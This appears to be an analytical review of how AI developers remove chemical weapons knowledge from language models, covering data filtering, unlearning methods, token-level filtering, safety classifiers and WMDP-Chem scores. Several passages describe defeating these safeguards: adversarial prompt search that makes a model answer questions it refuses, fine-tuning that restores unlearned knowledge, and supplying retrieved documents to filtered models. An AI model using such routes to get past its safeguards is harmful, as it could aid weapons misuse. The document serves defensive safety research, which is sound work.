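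A third approach comes close to the general purpose criterion. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) contains instructions for a language model to decide whether a conversation involves chemical weapons under the Convention. The answer is yes if the conversation links toxic chemicals to hostile use or gives actionable guidance for an attack. It is no if the chemistry is clearly for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or defence, and there is no such guidance. This works for conversations because users sometimes reveal what they want. Applied to training documents, the test would rightly spare the treaty annex and the medical chapter, but it would also spare the plant manual, which has an industrial purpose and gives no guidance for an attack.

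### A test for instruction

Among published tests, one by Li and colleagues comes closest to defining instruction without reference to a list, although they wrote it for computer security. To build a forget set of text about attacking computers, they searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for a list of keywords, then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10. A passage rated high if it contained procedural knowledge, details or code that would let a reader carry out an attack. Textbooks and other material about the same subject counted only if they contained enough clear technical detail by themselves. The researchers kept only passages that scored 9 or more.

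A chemical version could use the same wording but replace the topic with a cell of the grid. The tarvolene encyclopedia article and the treaty annex would score low, and the laboratory manual would score high. The plant manual would also score high, as long as the topic was liquids of tarvolene's type rather than tarvolene itself.

The words "by itself" exclude know-how scattered over several texts. The keyword search also limits recall, and a chemical developer who began by searching for listed names would again find at most 60% of the relevant texts, as in the example. The cut-off of 9 suits unlearning better than filtering. An unlearning method should generalize from its forget set, so a few hundred clear examples may work better than thousands of doubtful ones. A filter deletes only the documents it flags, so one that scores 8 stays in the training data.

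For a retain set, the researchers collected text on subjects such as databases and operating systems. They made a similar set for biology by leaving out papers that matched the topics of their questions. They ended up using Wikipedia text instead of either set, because their method worked better when the retain set was plainly unlike the forget set. They acknowledge that this left the method without a precise boundary between what to forget and what to keep. Anyone who writes careful counterparts for every cell may therefore find that the unlearning method cannot use them.

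### Examples written by a model

Real documents that teach weapons work are rare and awkward to handle, so developers often have a language model write the examples. Sharma and colleagues gave their constitution to a model that had not been trained to refuse requests, and it wrote questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. A second model removed any refusals, and the researchers made more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones. When they learn of a new threat, they can add a category to the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for experts to collect documents.

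They had less success with examples close to the boundary, which are useful only if someone has checked whether each one is harmful or benign. In another part of the project, a model invented attacks on the safeguard, and some of the supposedly benign text it produced was so similar to the harmful categories that it confused the classifier. They left that material out of the chemical version.

The easiest way to specify the text to remove is to name a domain. A developer can give a model the words "chemical weapons", have it list subtopics and write a textbook chapter on each, and use the chapters as a forget set. This takes an afternoon and no experts. But the subject's boundary then depends on what the model includes, and much public writing about chemical weapons concerns history, treaties and symptoms. The forget set would probably contain a lot of what doctors and inspectors need the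 model to keep. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would also write vaguely about the cells of the grid that matter most. Giving the model one cell at a time, along with its harmless counterparts, would fix the first problem. Fixing the second requires a model that doesn't refuse, and the developer has to keep the text it produces secure.

Model-written examples can also make a classifier look better than it is. Chen and colleagues, who used constitutional classifiers to filter pretraining data, had no labelled documents to test them on, so they generated some. For harmful documents, they had a model without refusals answer WMDP questions. For harmless ones, they had a model answer chemistry and biology exam questions. A large model given the constitution in its instructions scored an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller one trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The test therefore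 measured whether a classifier could tell answers to weapons questions from answers to exam questions. The harmless documents may not have included any ordinary process manuals or treaty text.

The ranking did not hold on real training data, where adding the large model as a second check made the filter worse than the small classifier alone. The researchers suggest that real documents differ from synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, whereas a classifier can learn the nuance from labelled examples. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they meant to remove. This is evidence of the filter's precision, but it doesn't show how much the filter missed, because the samples included only flagged documents.

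### Documents, passages and tokens

The rules so far delete whole documents. The process manual from the earlier seven-document collection has 100,000 words, including one chapter on tarvolene. Suppose that chapter is 5,000 words long. Under these rules, the only way to remove it is to delete the whole manual, including 95,000 words of harmless engineering, so only 5% of the deleted words would be worth deleting.

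If the developer splits the manual into chapters first, the filter can delete one and keep the rest. Even the crude name count works better on chapters. The manual's 100 matches average 1 per 1,000 words, below the threshold of 2, but if they all fall in the tarvolene chapter, the density there is 20 per 1,000 words. A few pages of the history of the dye industry may now exceed the threshold too, but deleting them removes less useful text than deleting the whole book. But splitting can also separate a passage from context it depends on. Page 12 of a chapter may give instructions for a substance that only page 1 names, and a classifier that is given only page 12 won't have the information needed to identify the substance.

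Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. They didn't have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field.

To label millions of tokens without experts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal signals into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. They selected 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at more than four standard deviations above their average. Neighbouring tokens also counted if any medical feature was active on them at all. Including neighbours matters for know-how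 because it lets the filter remove the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. The researchers then trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text in both directions because the words on either side of "virus" can show whether it belongs to medicine or to computing.

Once the classifier has flagged a token, the developer can remove it by leaving it visible but not training the model to predict it, or by replacing it with a blank marker. Leaving it visible keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something from it.

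Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a model on each version of the data. When the two methods reduced a model's handling of medical text equally, filtering tokens harmed its handling of biology less than filtering documents did. As in the worked example, this means token filtering had higher precision at equal recall.

Their tests of imperfect labels may be the most useful part for chemistry. When they labelled whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of its sentence or document, the classifier was only slightly worse. Chemists could therefore label documents, as they would anyway, and still get a filter that works on words. Random mistakes in the labels did more harm, and even a small increase in the error rate made filtering considerably less effective. The researchers could partly compensate by setting the threshold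 low, so that the filter caught almost everything medical and much else, and relying on a large model to relearn the harmless part from the remaining text. This lowered performance somewhat on every subject.

Medicine is an easier target than weapons know-how partly because it has its own vocabulary. The classifier learned to recognize tokens that belong to a subject. The plant manual uses the same vocabulary as every other plant manual, so it may contain no tokens specific to weapons work. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier removes text related to the unwanted knowledge, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model more capable, and that it may miss some influential text. They also say that this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information. Filtering by token reduces the amount of harmless text removed along with the harmful text, but the developer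 must still decide which text is harmful.

### Why a good specification is hard to publish

The better a specification is, the less willing its owner will be to share it. The headings are fairly harmless, and Sharma and colleagues published theirs. But a full labelling guide has to explain which details turn a general account into a usable one, and those are the details a would-be poisoner lacks. The labelled examples are more dangerous still, since half of them are text the developer wants to remove. Even the finished classifier needs protection, because someone could use it to find dangerous documents to read. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their system for security reasons.

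If the specification is secret, outsiders can't repeat the search and count the errors, as they could with a chemical list. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing the headings and the harmless counterparts, showing the labelling guide to vetted reviewers, and keeping the examples and the classifier private. The public then knows what the developer intends to remove, but has to rely on the reviewers' assessment of how well the filter removes it.

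Li and colleagues faced the same difficulty with WMDP and used proxies. Their questions test knowledge at the middle of three hazard levels, in the hope that a model that loses this knowledge will also lose the most hazardous kind. A question may cover an earlier step towards the hazard, one component of it, or, as in chemistry, something closely related to it. After the experts had checked the questions, outside lawyers helped assess whether publishing them complied with the Export Administration Regulations and the separate American rules on military goods. This legal review did not assess how well the questions work as proxies.

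The researchers tested the biology proxies against 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. A small model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging but covers only one model and one subject. The researchers report no such test for chemistry, which they chose not to unlearn because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. A developer who wants a chemical proxy should therefore keep a private set of sensitive questions and check that scores on it move together with scores on the proxy questions.

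In the nuclear field, two organisations shared a specification even though neither could show the other everything. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knows which details matter for a nuclear weapon but must keep much of that knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran the classifier on them, and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the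 cycle.

In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported that the remaining 5.2% were benign conversations mislabelled as harmful, but later corrected this to say that they were harmful conversations the classifier missed.

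If the test produced no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt, so 3.8% of all prompts equals 5.2% of the harmful ones. That means about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a mixture no real service would see. If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were benign. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of almost 4%, which would mean many false alarms across millions of conversations.

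When the company ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it produced some false positives. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from the company's testers, who did not know it was running.

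The same arrangement could work for chemistry, with a government laboratory or the OPCW's experts writing the indicators. Artificial test documents would work as well for training data as artificial prompts do for conversations, though the developer would need many more benign documents, including ordinary process manuals. The boundary may be harder to find than it was for nuclear weapons, because the NNSA could draw on decades of official decisions about which nuclear facts to keep secret, whereas factories that make paint and medicine use much of the know-how in the chemical grid every day.

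## What filtering and unlearning experiments have found

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing a filter built from a list of chemicals with one built from a description of know-how. The nearest evidence comes from a study that filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, from experiments on biology and medicine, and from one recent paper on unlearning chemistry.

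### Four kinds of weapon at once

Before Chen and colleagues could delete anything from their training data, they needed a way to score every document in it. They counted six methods and described five types, two of which came in two versions:

| Type | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, judges the text | moderate |
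| Prompted classifier | A large language model judges the text against written rules | high |
| Holdout loss | A program compares how well two models predict the text | high |
| Word-pair classifier | A simple program weighs the pairs of words in the text | low |
| Name count | A program measures how densely listed names occur | lowest |

The researchers measured holdout loss by comparing how well two models predicted the words of a new document. One was an ordinary model, and the other had been trained on harmful text or given examples of it in its instructions. If the second model predicted the words much better, the document probably resembled the harmful examples. A developer can build this kind of filter from examples, without a written definition, but an outsider would struggle to say what it removes.

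The large prompted model had done slightly better on artificial test documents, but running it over a whole training collection would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the small trained classifier. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Otherwise the second model might have scored lower simply because it had trained on less text.

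They measured harmful knowledge with questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Chem. For harmless knowledge they used several tests, including MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should still get 25% right, and they subtracted this from both scores:

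share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, although its raw score fell by only 2.9 points. Subtracting the chance level is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy score has a margin of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction in the model's advantage would be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

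The unfiltered model also had little relevant knowledge to remove. Assuming the models guessed when they didn't have the answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8%. GPT-4 scored 82% on WMDP's biology questions and 65% on its chemistry questions in 2024. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same filter would reduce a much stronger model's knowledge by a third.

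At the threshold the researchers chose, filtering did not significantly lower scores on any test of harmless knowledge. Stricter thresholds harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology more than other subjects, as expected if the classifier's mistakes fall mainly on texts that resemble weapons work.

### Names added to a classifier

Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding the name count to the trained classifier. They suggest that the classifier already caught much of the harmful text that contained the names.

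If that is the reason, the name list was redundant rather than useless. But the documents that only the name count flagged could instead have been texts like the tarvolene treaty annex, which are full of names but would teach a model few of the answers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it's also possible that the list was poor.

The researchers never trained a model on data filtered by names alone, so their study does not measure how much a target defined by substances removes by itself. Their list also covered four kinds of weapon, not only chemical ones. The result is useful to a developer who already has a good classifier and is deciding whether to add a list, but much less useful to one who has only the list.

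They also give no separate score for chemistry. If they used all of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, a fall of 3.8 points in biology could produce the overall fall of 2.9 with no change in chemistry. The 33% figure is therefore not evidence that filtering removes a third of a model's knowledge of chemical weapons.

### The 2024 unlearning results

Li and colleagues report separate scores for each subject, but they unlearned only biology and computer security because they doubted that the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the drawbacks. The models are long out of date, but the pattern in the scores is still informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU, their unlearning method.

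| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP-Chem | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

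The chemistry scores barely moved. It is encouraging that the method left a neighbouring science mostly intact, but developers can't expect unlearning biological weapons knowledge to remove chemical weapons knowledge too, so they need to target that separately.

Virology scores fell much further, with two of the three models dropping to roughly the level of guessing on ordinary exam questions that a medical student might answer. College biology scores were largely preserved, so the damage was concentrated on the harmless subject closest to the target. The average over all subjects fell by only one or two points, which hides this damage almost completely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method unlearned too much and attribute this partly to their retain set of general Wikipedia text.

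More harmless knowledge is at risk in chemistry than in biology. Virology is a fairly small part of biology, but the harmless subjects closest to chemical weapons know-how include organic synthesis, toxicology and process engineering, which whole industries depend on. This is presumably why the researchers hesitated, though they don't say so explicitly.

Three older unlearning methods also lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Chem score, to between 33.8% and 41.4%, although they targeted biology and computer security too. But its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to between 40.7% and 51.2%. The models had become worse in general, not just at dangerous chemistry, so a low WMDP-Chem score means little without scores on harmless subjects.

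Knowledge that RMU removed was hard to recover by prompting. The researchers ran a program that searches for text that will make a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. It succeeded with the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, although they tried just one question per subject. But when they unlearned computer security in a similar model and then fine-tuned it on the forget set, its score recovered. They concede that RMU, which changes only three of a model's layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

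### Chemistry as the target

In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied unlearning to chemistry knowledge, but they mainly studied how compression affects it. Developers usually round a model's internal numbers before release to save memory, and in this study the numbers were rounded to 16 possible levels. Unlearning methods tend to spread their changes over billions of numbers, so each change is tiny. Rounding may then put many of the numbers at the same level as before unlearning and bring the forgotten knowledge back.

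The researchers' method, MANSU, first estimates which layers contribute most to the answers the model should forget. It then trains only those layers to make those answers wrong, while protecting the weights that matter most for other knowledge. Finally, it enlarges changes too small to survive rounding.

Their results for WMDP-Chem on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, include these:

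| Method | Questions to forget | The same, after compression | Questions to retain | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | not reported | 53.3% | 60.3% |
| MANSU | 33.3% | 30.7% | 39.8% | 58.4% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 22.7% | 26.9% | 53.8% |
| GU+SimNPO | 27.3% | 27.3% | 23.1% | 23.0% |

On a second model, Qwen-3-8B, MANSU reduced the score on the questions to forget from 56.0% to 30.7%, while the MMLU score fell from 74.1% to 71.4%. Unlearning is therefore feasible for chemistry, which Li and colleagues feared it might not be, at least when its side effects are measured by a general exam.

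But that exam is a weak test of how much useful knowledge the model lost. The researchers used 400 MMLU questions spread over many subjects, so only a handful can have been about chemistry. In the 2024 experiments, virology scores collapsed while the MMLU average hardly changed, and ordinary chemistry scores could have done the same here. The "questions to retain" don't show whether they did, because they also come from WMDP-Chem. With MANSU, Llama lost about 71% of its advantage over guessing on the questions to forget and 48% on those to retain, so the method evidently did not separate them very well. A developer would want to know whether the model could still help with a college course or explain how to purify a medicine, and neither set of questions tests that.

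The comparison with NPO, an older method, also suggests that the choice is less clear than Sadhu and colleagues imply. NPO lowered Llama's score on the chemistry questions to the level of guessing, and the score stayed there after the model was compressed. But it also lowered the MMLU score by 6.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the newer method. Someone who cared a great deal about removing weapons knowledge and little about general ability might still prefer NPO. The study by Sadhu and colleagues is a preprint, and some of its baseline results for biology and computer security differ between tables, so independent researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures.

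The more basic problem for choosing a removal target is that the researchers seem to have used questions from the benchmark itself as the forget set, rather than documents selected by substance or by stage. If so, the target is whatever WMDP-Chem covers, and the largest category of its questions concerns general knowledge. A model could score much lower on the benchmark by forgetting facts about chemicals while keeping most of its weapons know-how.

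### The strongest case for filtering

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that filtering can work, although it covers only biology. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, taking the last 50 billion from higher-quality, more specialized text.

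Their filter starts with a blocklist. To build it, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers, the biology forget set that Li and colleagues had published. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strong version of the filter, the program deleted these documents. The weak version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which could clear them. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents in that phase and the weak filter 4.96%, so the classifier spared nearly half of the documents the blocklist would have deleted.

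Filtering also used less than 1% as much computation as training, mostly because a simple word search handled over 90% of the documents and the classifier had to process only the rest.

The filtered models scored about as low as random guessing on a version of the WMDP biology test that requires completing the answer instead of choosing from four options. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that disrupts a model's internal signals when they relate to a forbidden subject. The researchers suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, so some of the remaining score may not reflect biological knowledge. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

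The most impressive result was that the filtered models resisted learning the missing knowledge even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Circuit breaking lost its effect much sooner, even when the fine-tuning text was harmless. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't monitor conversations or withdraw access, so the model's lack of knowledge may be the only protection left.

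The result does not transfer easily to chemistry. The blocklist came from papers that included the sources of the WMDP questions, so the filter was well matched to the test. This fairly tests whether filtering can prevent a model from learning a chosen body of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the same terms would find dangerous biology that the papers don't discuss. Li and colleagues published no such collection of papers for chemistry, so anyone repeating the experiment there would first have to decide what belongs in one.

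The blocklist's terms came from research papers, so they could include terms for laboratory techniques as well as the names of microbes. Its success therefore doesn't show that a filter built from the Schedules, which list substances, would work. Terms for techniques may also be more distinctive in virology than in chemistry. A document that uses two specialized virology terms is probably about virology, whereas two purification terms could come from a manual on making paint.

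### How quickly models relearn

Later experiments with medical knowledge suggest that resistance depends a lot on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, from a set of educational web pages and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on medical journal articles and measured how much text each needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

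After ordinary filtering, their largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens. This figure should not be compared directly with the 300 million tokens that the filtered biology models withstood, because the tests, model sizes and filters all differed. A model can get better at predicting the next word of a journal article partly by learning the style of such articles, which probably takes much less training than learning to answer questions about their content.

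Glarou and Jaggi then added a step similar to unlearning. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the deleted documents to make the model worse at medicine. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, twenty times as many as with filtering alone. Its performance on general text hardly suffered, though it did somewhat worse on biology. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on, so an attacker with suitable text could still do this training. For specialized know-how, finding the text may be harder than training on it.

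The filter removed the top 20% of tokens by medical content, but the extra step used only documents in the top 5%. A developer removing chemical weapons knowledge could do the same, deleting a fairly wide range of documents that teach a stage of weapons work but using only the clearest examples for active suppression. This would reduce the risk that doubtful examples, such as the plant manual on purifying liquids like tarvolene, teach the model to be bad at ordinary chemistry.

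A filter determines which documents a model trains on, but it doesn't directly control what the model learns from them, as Glarou and Jaggi also point out. The remaining text may still teach some of the unwanted subject, and removing more of it also removes more harmless knowledge. Better labels can help only up to a point, because even perfect ones would not stop a model from combining what it learned from harmless texts.

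### Jerry Wei's objection and a reply

Anthropic's published study gave a fairly positive impression of filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, later explained on X why Anthropic had decided it wasn't the right approach for chemical and biological weapons.

Wei grants that filtering is appealing because if a model contains no dangerous knowledge, nobody has to worry about users tricking it or thieves copying it. But when Anthropic removed only very specific information, such as text directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the effect on the model's abilities in those subjects was relatively small. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved it, but that success would probably have required removing such a wide range of biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expects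 models to rely increasingly on tools for looking things up. Anthropic apparently tried filtering the material they look up too, but this didn't provide enough assurance. He prefers classifiers that check a model's conversations, because developers can update them quickly when a new threat appears.

Wei gave no figures, and Anthropic developed the conversation classifiers that he recommends. Still, his account is less at odds with the work of Chen and colleagues than it first appears. Their filtering removed a third of a small advantage over guessing. One can reasonably call that both a success for a first attempt at filtering and a relatively small effect for a company that needs to be confident its model won't help build a weapon.

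A researcher on *Deep Ignorance* replied that anecdotes from companies are helpful but that people should see more evidence before giving up on filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked what the tests measured, since a model may do well on textbook questions and badly on practical tasks, or the reverse.

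His team found that replacing flagged documents with additional general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless biological knowledge. If Anthropic had used unrelated text instead, it might have overestimated how much scientific knowledge a model must lose to filtering. For chemistry, a developer could replace a deleted weapons manual with ordinary texts on synthesis or purification. This would help chemistry students, but it would also give the model more of the general knowledge from which it might infer what the manual taught, so the trade-off could be less favorable than in biology.

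The replier also thinks the answer depends on who needs the knowledge. If only a few scientists need it, a developer could train a filtered model for the public, then train a copy further on the deleted text and offer it only to registered specialists. This arrangement is easier to defend for expert virology than for process chemistry, which many engineers use.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper way to get a similar result. The company worked with AE Studio on a method called GRAM, which gives a model a removable compartment for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, only the virology compartment changes. The developer can later delete that compartment from the public version and keep it in a version for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run produced a model with 2⁴ = 16 configurations.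 Removing a compartment worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, even when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with a small amount of malicious data.

This is early work, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model. The experiments covered virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, so they don't show whether chemistry would separate as cleanly. The developer still has to decide which texts belong in each compartment. Sorting text by the chemical names in the Schedules would fill the removable compartment with treaty law and toxicology and leave the plant manual in the main model.

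Wei and his critic disagree most about models that a company keeps on its own servers, because there they can choose among safeguards. The case for filtering is much stronger for open-weight models, and some developers already use it. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company reused filters from an earlier model to remove harmful text, especially on biosecurity. A researcher told Fortune that companies disclose very little about such work. This makes it difficult to know how many unpublished experiments support either side.

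### What a model can infer or look up

Even a perfect filter would leave a model with ways to obtain an answer that it never learned directly. Suppose a user asks how to carry out one stage of work with tarvolene. The model might recall the answer from a text, infer it from general chemistry, or find it with a search tool. Call the chances of these r, i and s. If they are independent, then:

chance of an answer = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − i) × (1 − s)

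A narrow filter that works perfectly reduces r to zero but leaves i and s as they were. With invented numbers, and r at 0.6 before filtering, the results are:

| Ability to infer | Search tool | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (i = 0.3) | none | 72% | 30% |
| Strong (i = 0.6) | none | 84% | 60% |
| Weak (i = 0.3) | useful half the time (s = 0.5) | 86% | 65% |
| Strong (i = 0.6) | useful half the time (s = 0.5) | 92% | 80% |

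The filter does the same job in every row, but its benefit shrinks from 42 percentage points to 12. A similar effect may explain why *Deep Ignorance* reports strong results while Wei is disappointed. *Deep Ignorance* tested fairly small models on knowledge questions, mostly without outside help. Anthropic has to worry about larger models that reason at length and use tools.

Broad filtering would also lower i, by removing some of the chemistry from which a model makes its inferences. Deleting the plant manual would lower i somewhat, but so would deleting many ordinary textbooks. Targeting know-how covers more of the relevant text than targeting a list of names, but it has the same problem, because chemists and engineers learn the general principles behind each stage at university.

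It is still uncertain how much models can weaken filtering by inferring what was removed. In the discussion of Wei's post, some people suggested that more capable models would fill in the missing parts themselves, and others objected that nobody had shown this. The limited published evidence suggests otherwise. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective as models grew, and in the GRAM experiments, the gap between having a compartment and lacking it widened up to five billion parameters. But both studies mainly measured how well a model predicts text, and neither tested large models that can reason step by step. A participant in the same discussion estimated that training a model of about six billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs roughly $20,000. At that price, several groups could afford to test inference in chemistry at a modest scale, though not at the scale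 that worries Wei.

The evidence is firmer on models that can look things up. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had retrieved it. Circuit breaking offered some protection against this, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. However, none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

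A search tool is most helpful to someone who knows what to search for. A filtered model can explain a chapter of a plant manual to a user who has already found the right one. Otherwise, the model has to work out that such a manual would be relevant, and filtering may have removed some of the text that would have helped it do so. Filtering can therefore slow an attacker down even when it can't prevent the model from understanding a document. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also restrict the search tool and monitor its use, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any collection of documents.

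## Measuring which kinds of know-how remain

Most of the experiments on filtering and unlearning judged success only by the share of WMDP questions that a model answered correctly. That share can fall because the model lost facts about particular chemicals or because it lost knowledge of how to carry out a stage of weapons work, and a developer choosing what to remove needs to know which.

### What the total hides

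Li and colleagues published the number of questions in each category of WMDP-Chem. These counts determine how precisely the test can measure each category. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%:

| Category | Questions | Share of test | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
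| General knowledge | 127 | 31% | ±9 points |
| Synthesis | 78 | 19% | ±11 points |
| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | 16% | ±12 points |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | 10% | ±15 points |
| Sourcing/procurement | 41 | 10% | ±15 points |
| Analysis/verification | 21 | 5% | ±21 points |
| Purification | 19 | 5% | ±22 points |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | 4% | ±25 points |
| All | 408 | 100% | ±5 points |

The margin for the whole test agrees with published ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model called CWM, gives WMDP-Chem scores for four models with margins of 4.2 to 4.6 points. But if a model gets half the purification questions right, its true accuracy on that subject could be anywhere from 28% to 72%, so it might be close to guessing or able to answer most such questions correctly.

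Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions in every category correctly, and two developers try to remove its dangerous knowledge. The first removes all the general knowledge, which is mostly facts, so the model guesses on those questions and gets 25% right. Its total score falls to 62.9%. The second removes knowledge of synthesis, procurement and purification instead, and the total score falls to 61.4%. The difference between the two totals is well within the margin of error, but the first model still has all its original know-how.

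A very low total can also mislead. If a model guesses on everything except purification, where it still gets 80% right, its total is:

(389 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.80) ÷ 408 ≈ 27.6%

This score is statistically indistinguishable from guessing on the whole test. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is fair for the subject as a whole, but not for a stage with only 19 questions.

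Developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing a model on the same questions before and after filtering or unlearning, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Even then, 19 questions are very few. If a model drops from 15 correct answers on purification to 9, because it now misses seven questions it had answered correctly and gets one it had missed, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Most researchers would therefore not call the 32-point drop statistically significant.

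The categories also don't separate questions about listed chemicals from questions about unlisted ones. A filter built from the Schedules might lower the synthesis score only by removing text about listed chemicals, and readers couldn't tell this from the score.

### Scores since 2024

In 2024 GPT-4 scored 64.7% on WMDP-Chem, the highest score in the original study. Newer models do considerably better. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon gives its model 71%, compared with 66% and 63% for two earlier ones. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) has the highest scores in this group:

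| Model | WMDP-Chem | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.7% | Li and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | Meta |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | Meta |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | Meta |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | Meta |
| Muse Spark | 85.6% | Meta |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 87.2% | Meta |

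The two results for Llama 4 Maverick are close, which suggests the test gives fairly stable totals. For comparison, Meta cites an expert baseline of about 60% on a subset of the WMDP questions.

Even the top score, Muse Spark Contemplating's 87.2%, gives little information about individual stages. If the model answered all 408 questions, it got about 52 wrong. Purification and analysis have only 40 questions between them, so it could have missed all 40 and still earned that score, though this is very unlikely.

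The rise since 2024 isn't purely a rise in knowledge either. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 choose an answer letter without any examples to follow, whereas Muse Spark Contemplating reasons at length and coordinates several agents before it answers. It may therefore infer some answers it never learned directly, and it could still infer them after a filter had removed the texts that contained them.

High scores make the test more useful for measuring removal. The unfiltered model in Anthropic's filtering study scored only 8.7 points above guessing. A model that scores 87% is 62 points above guessing, so a developer would have a much better chance of seeing which categories' scores fell.

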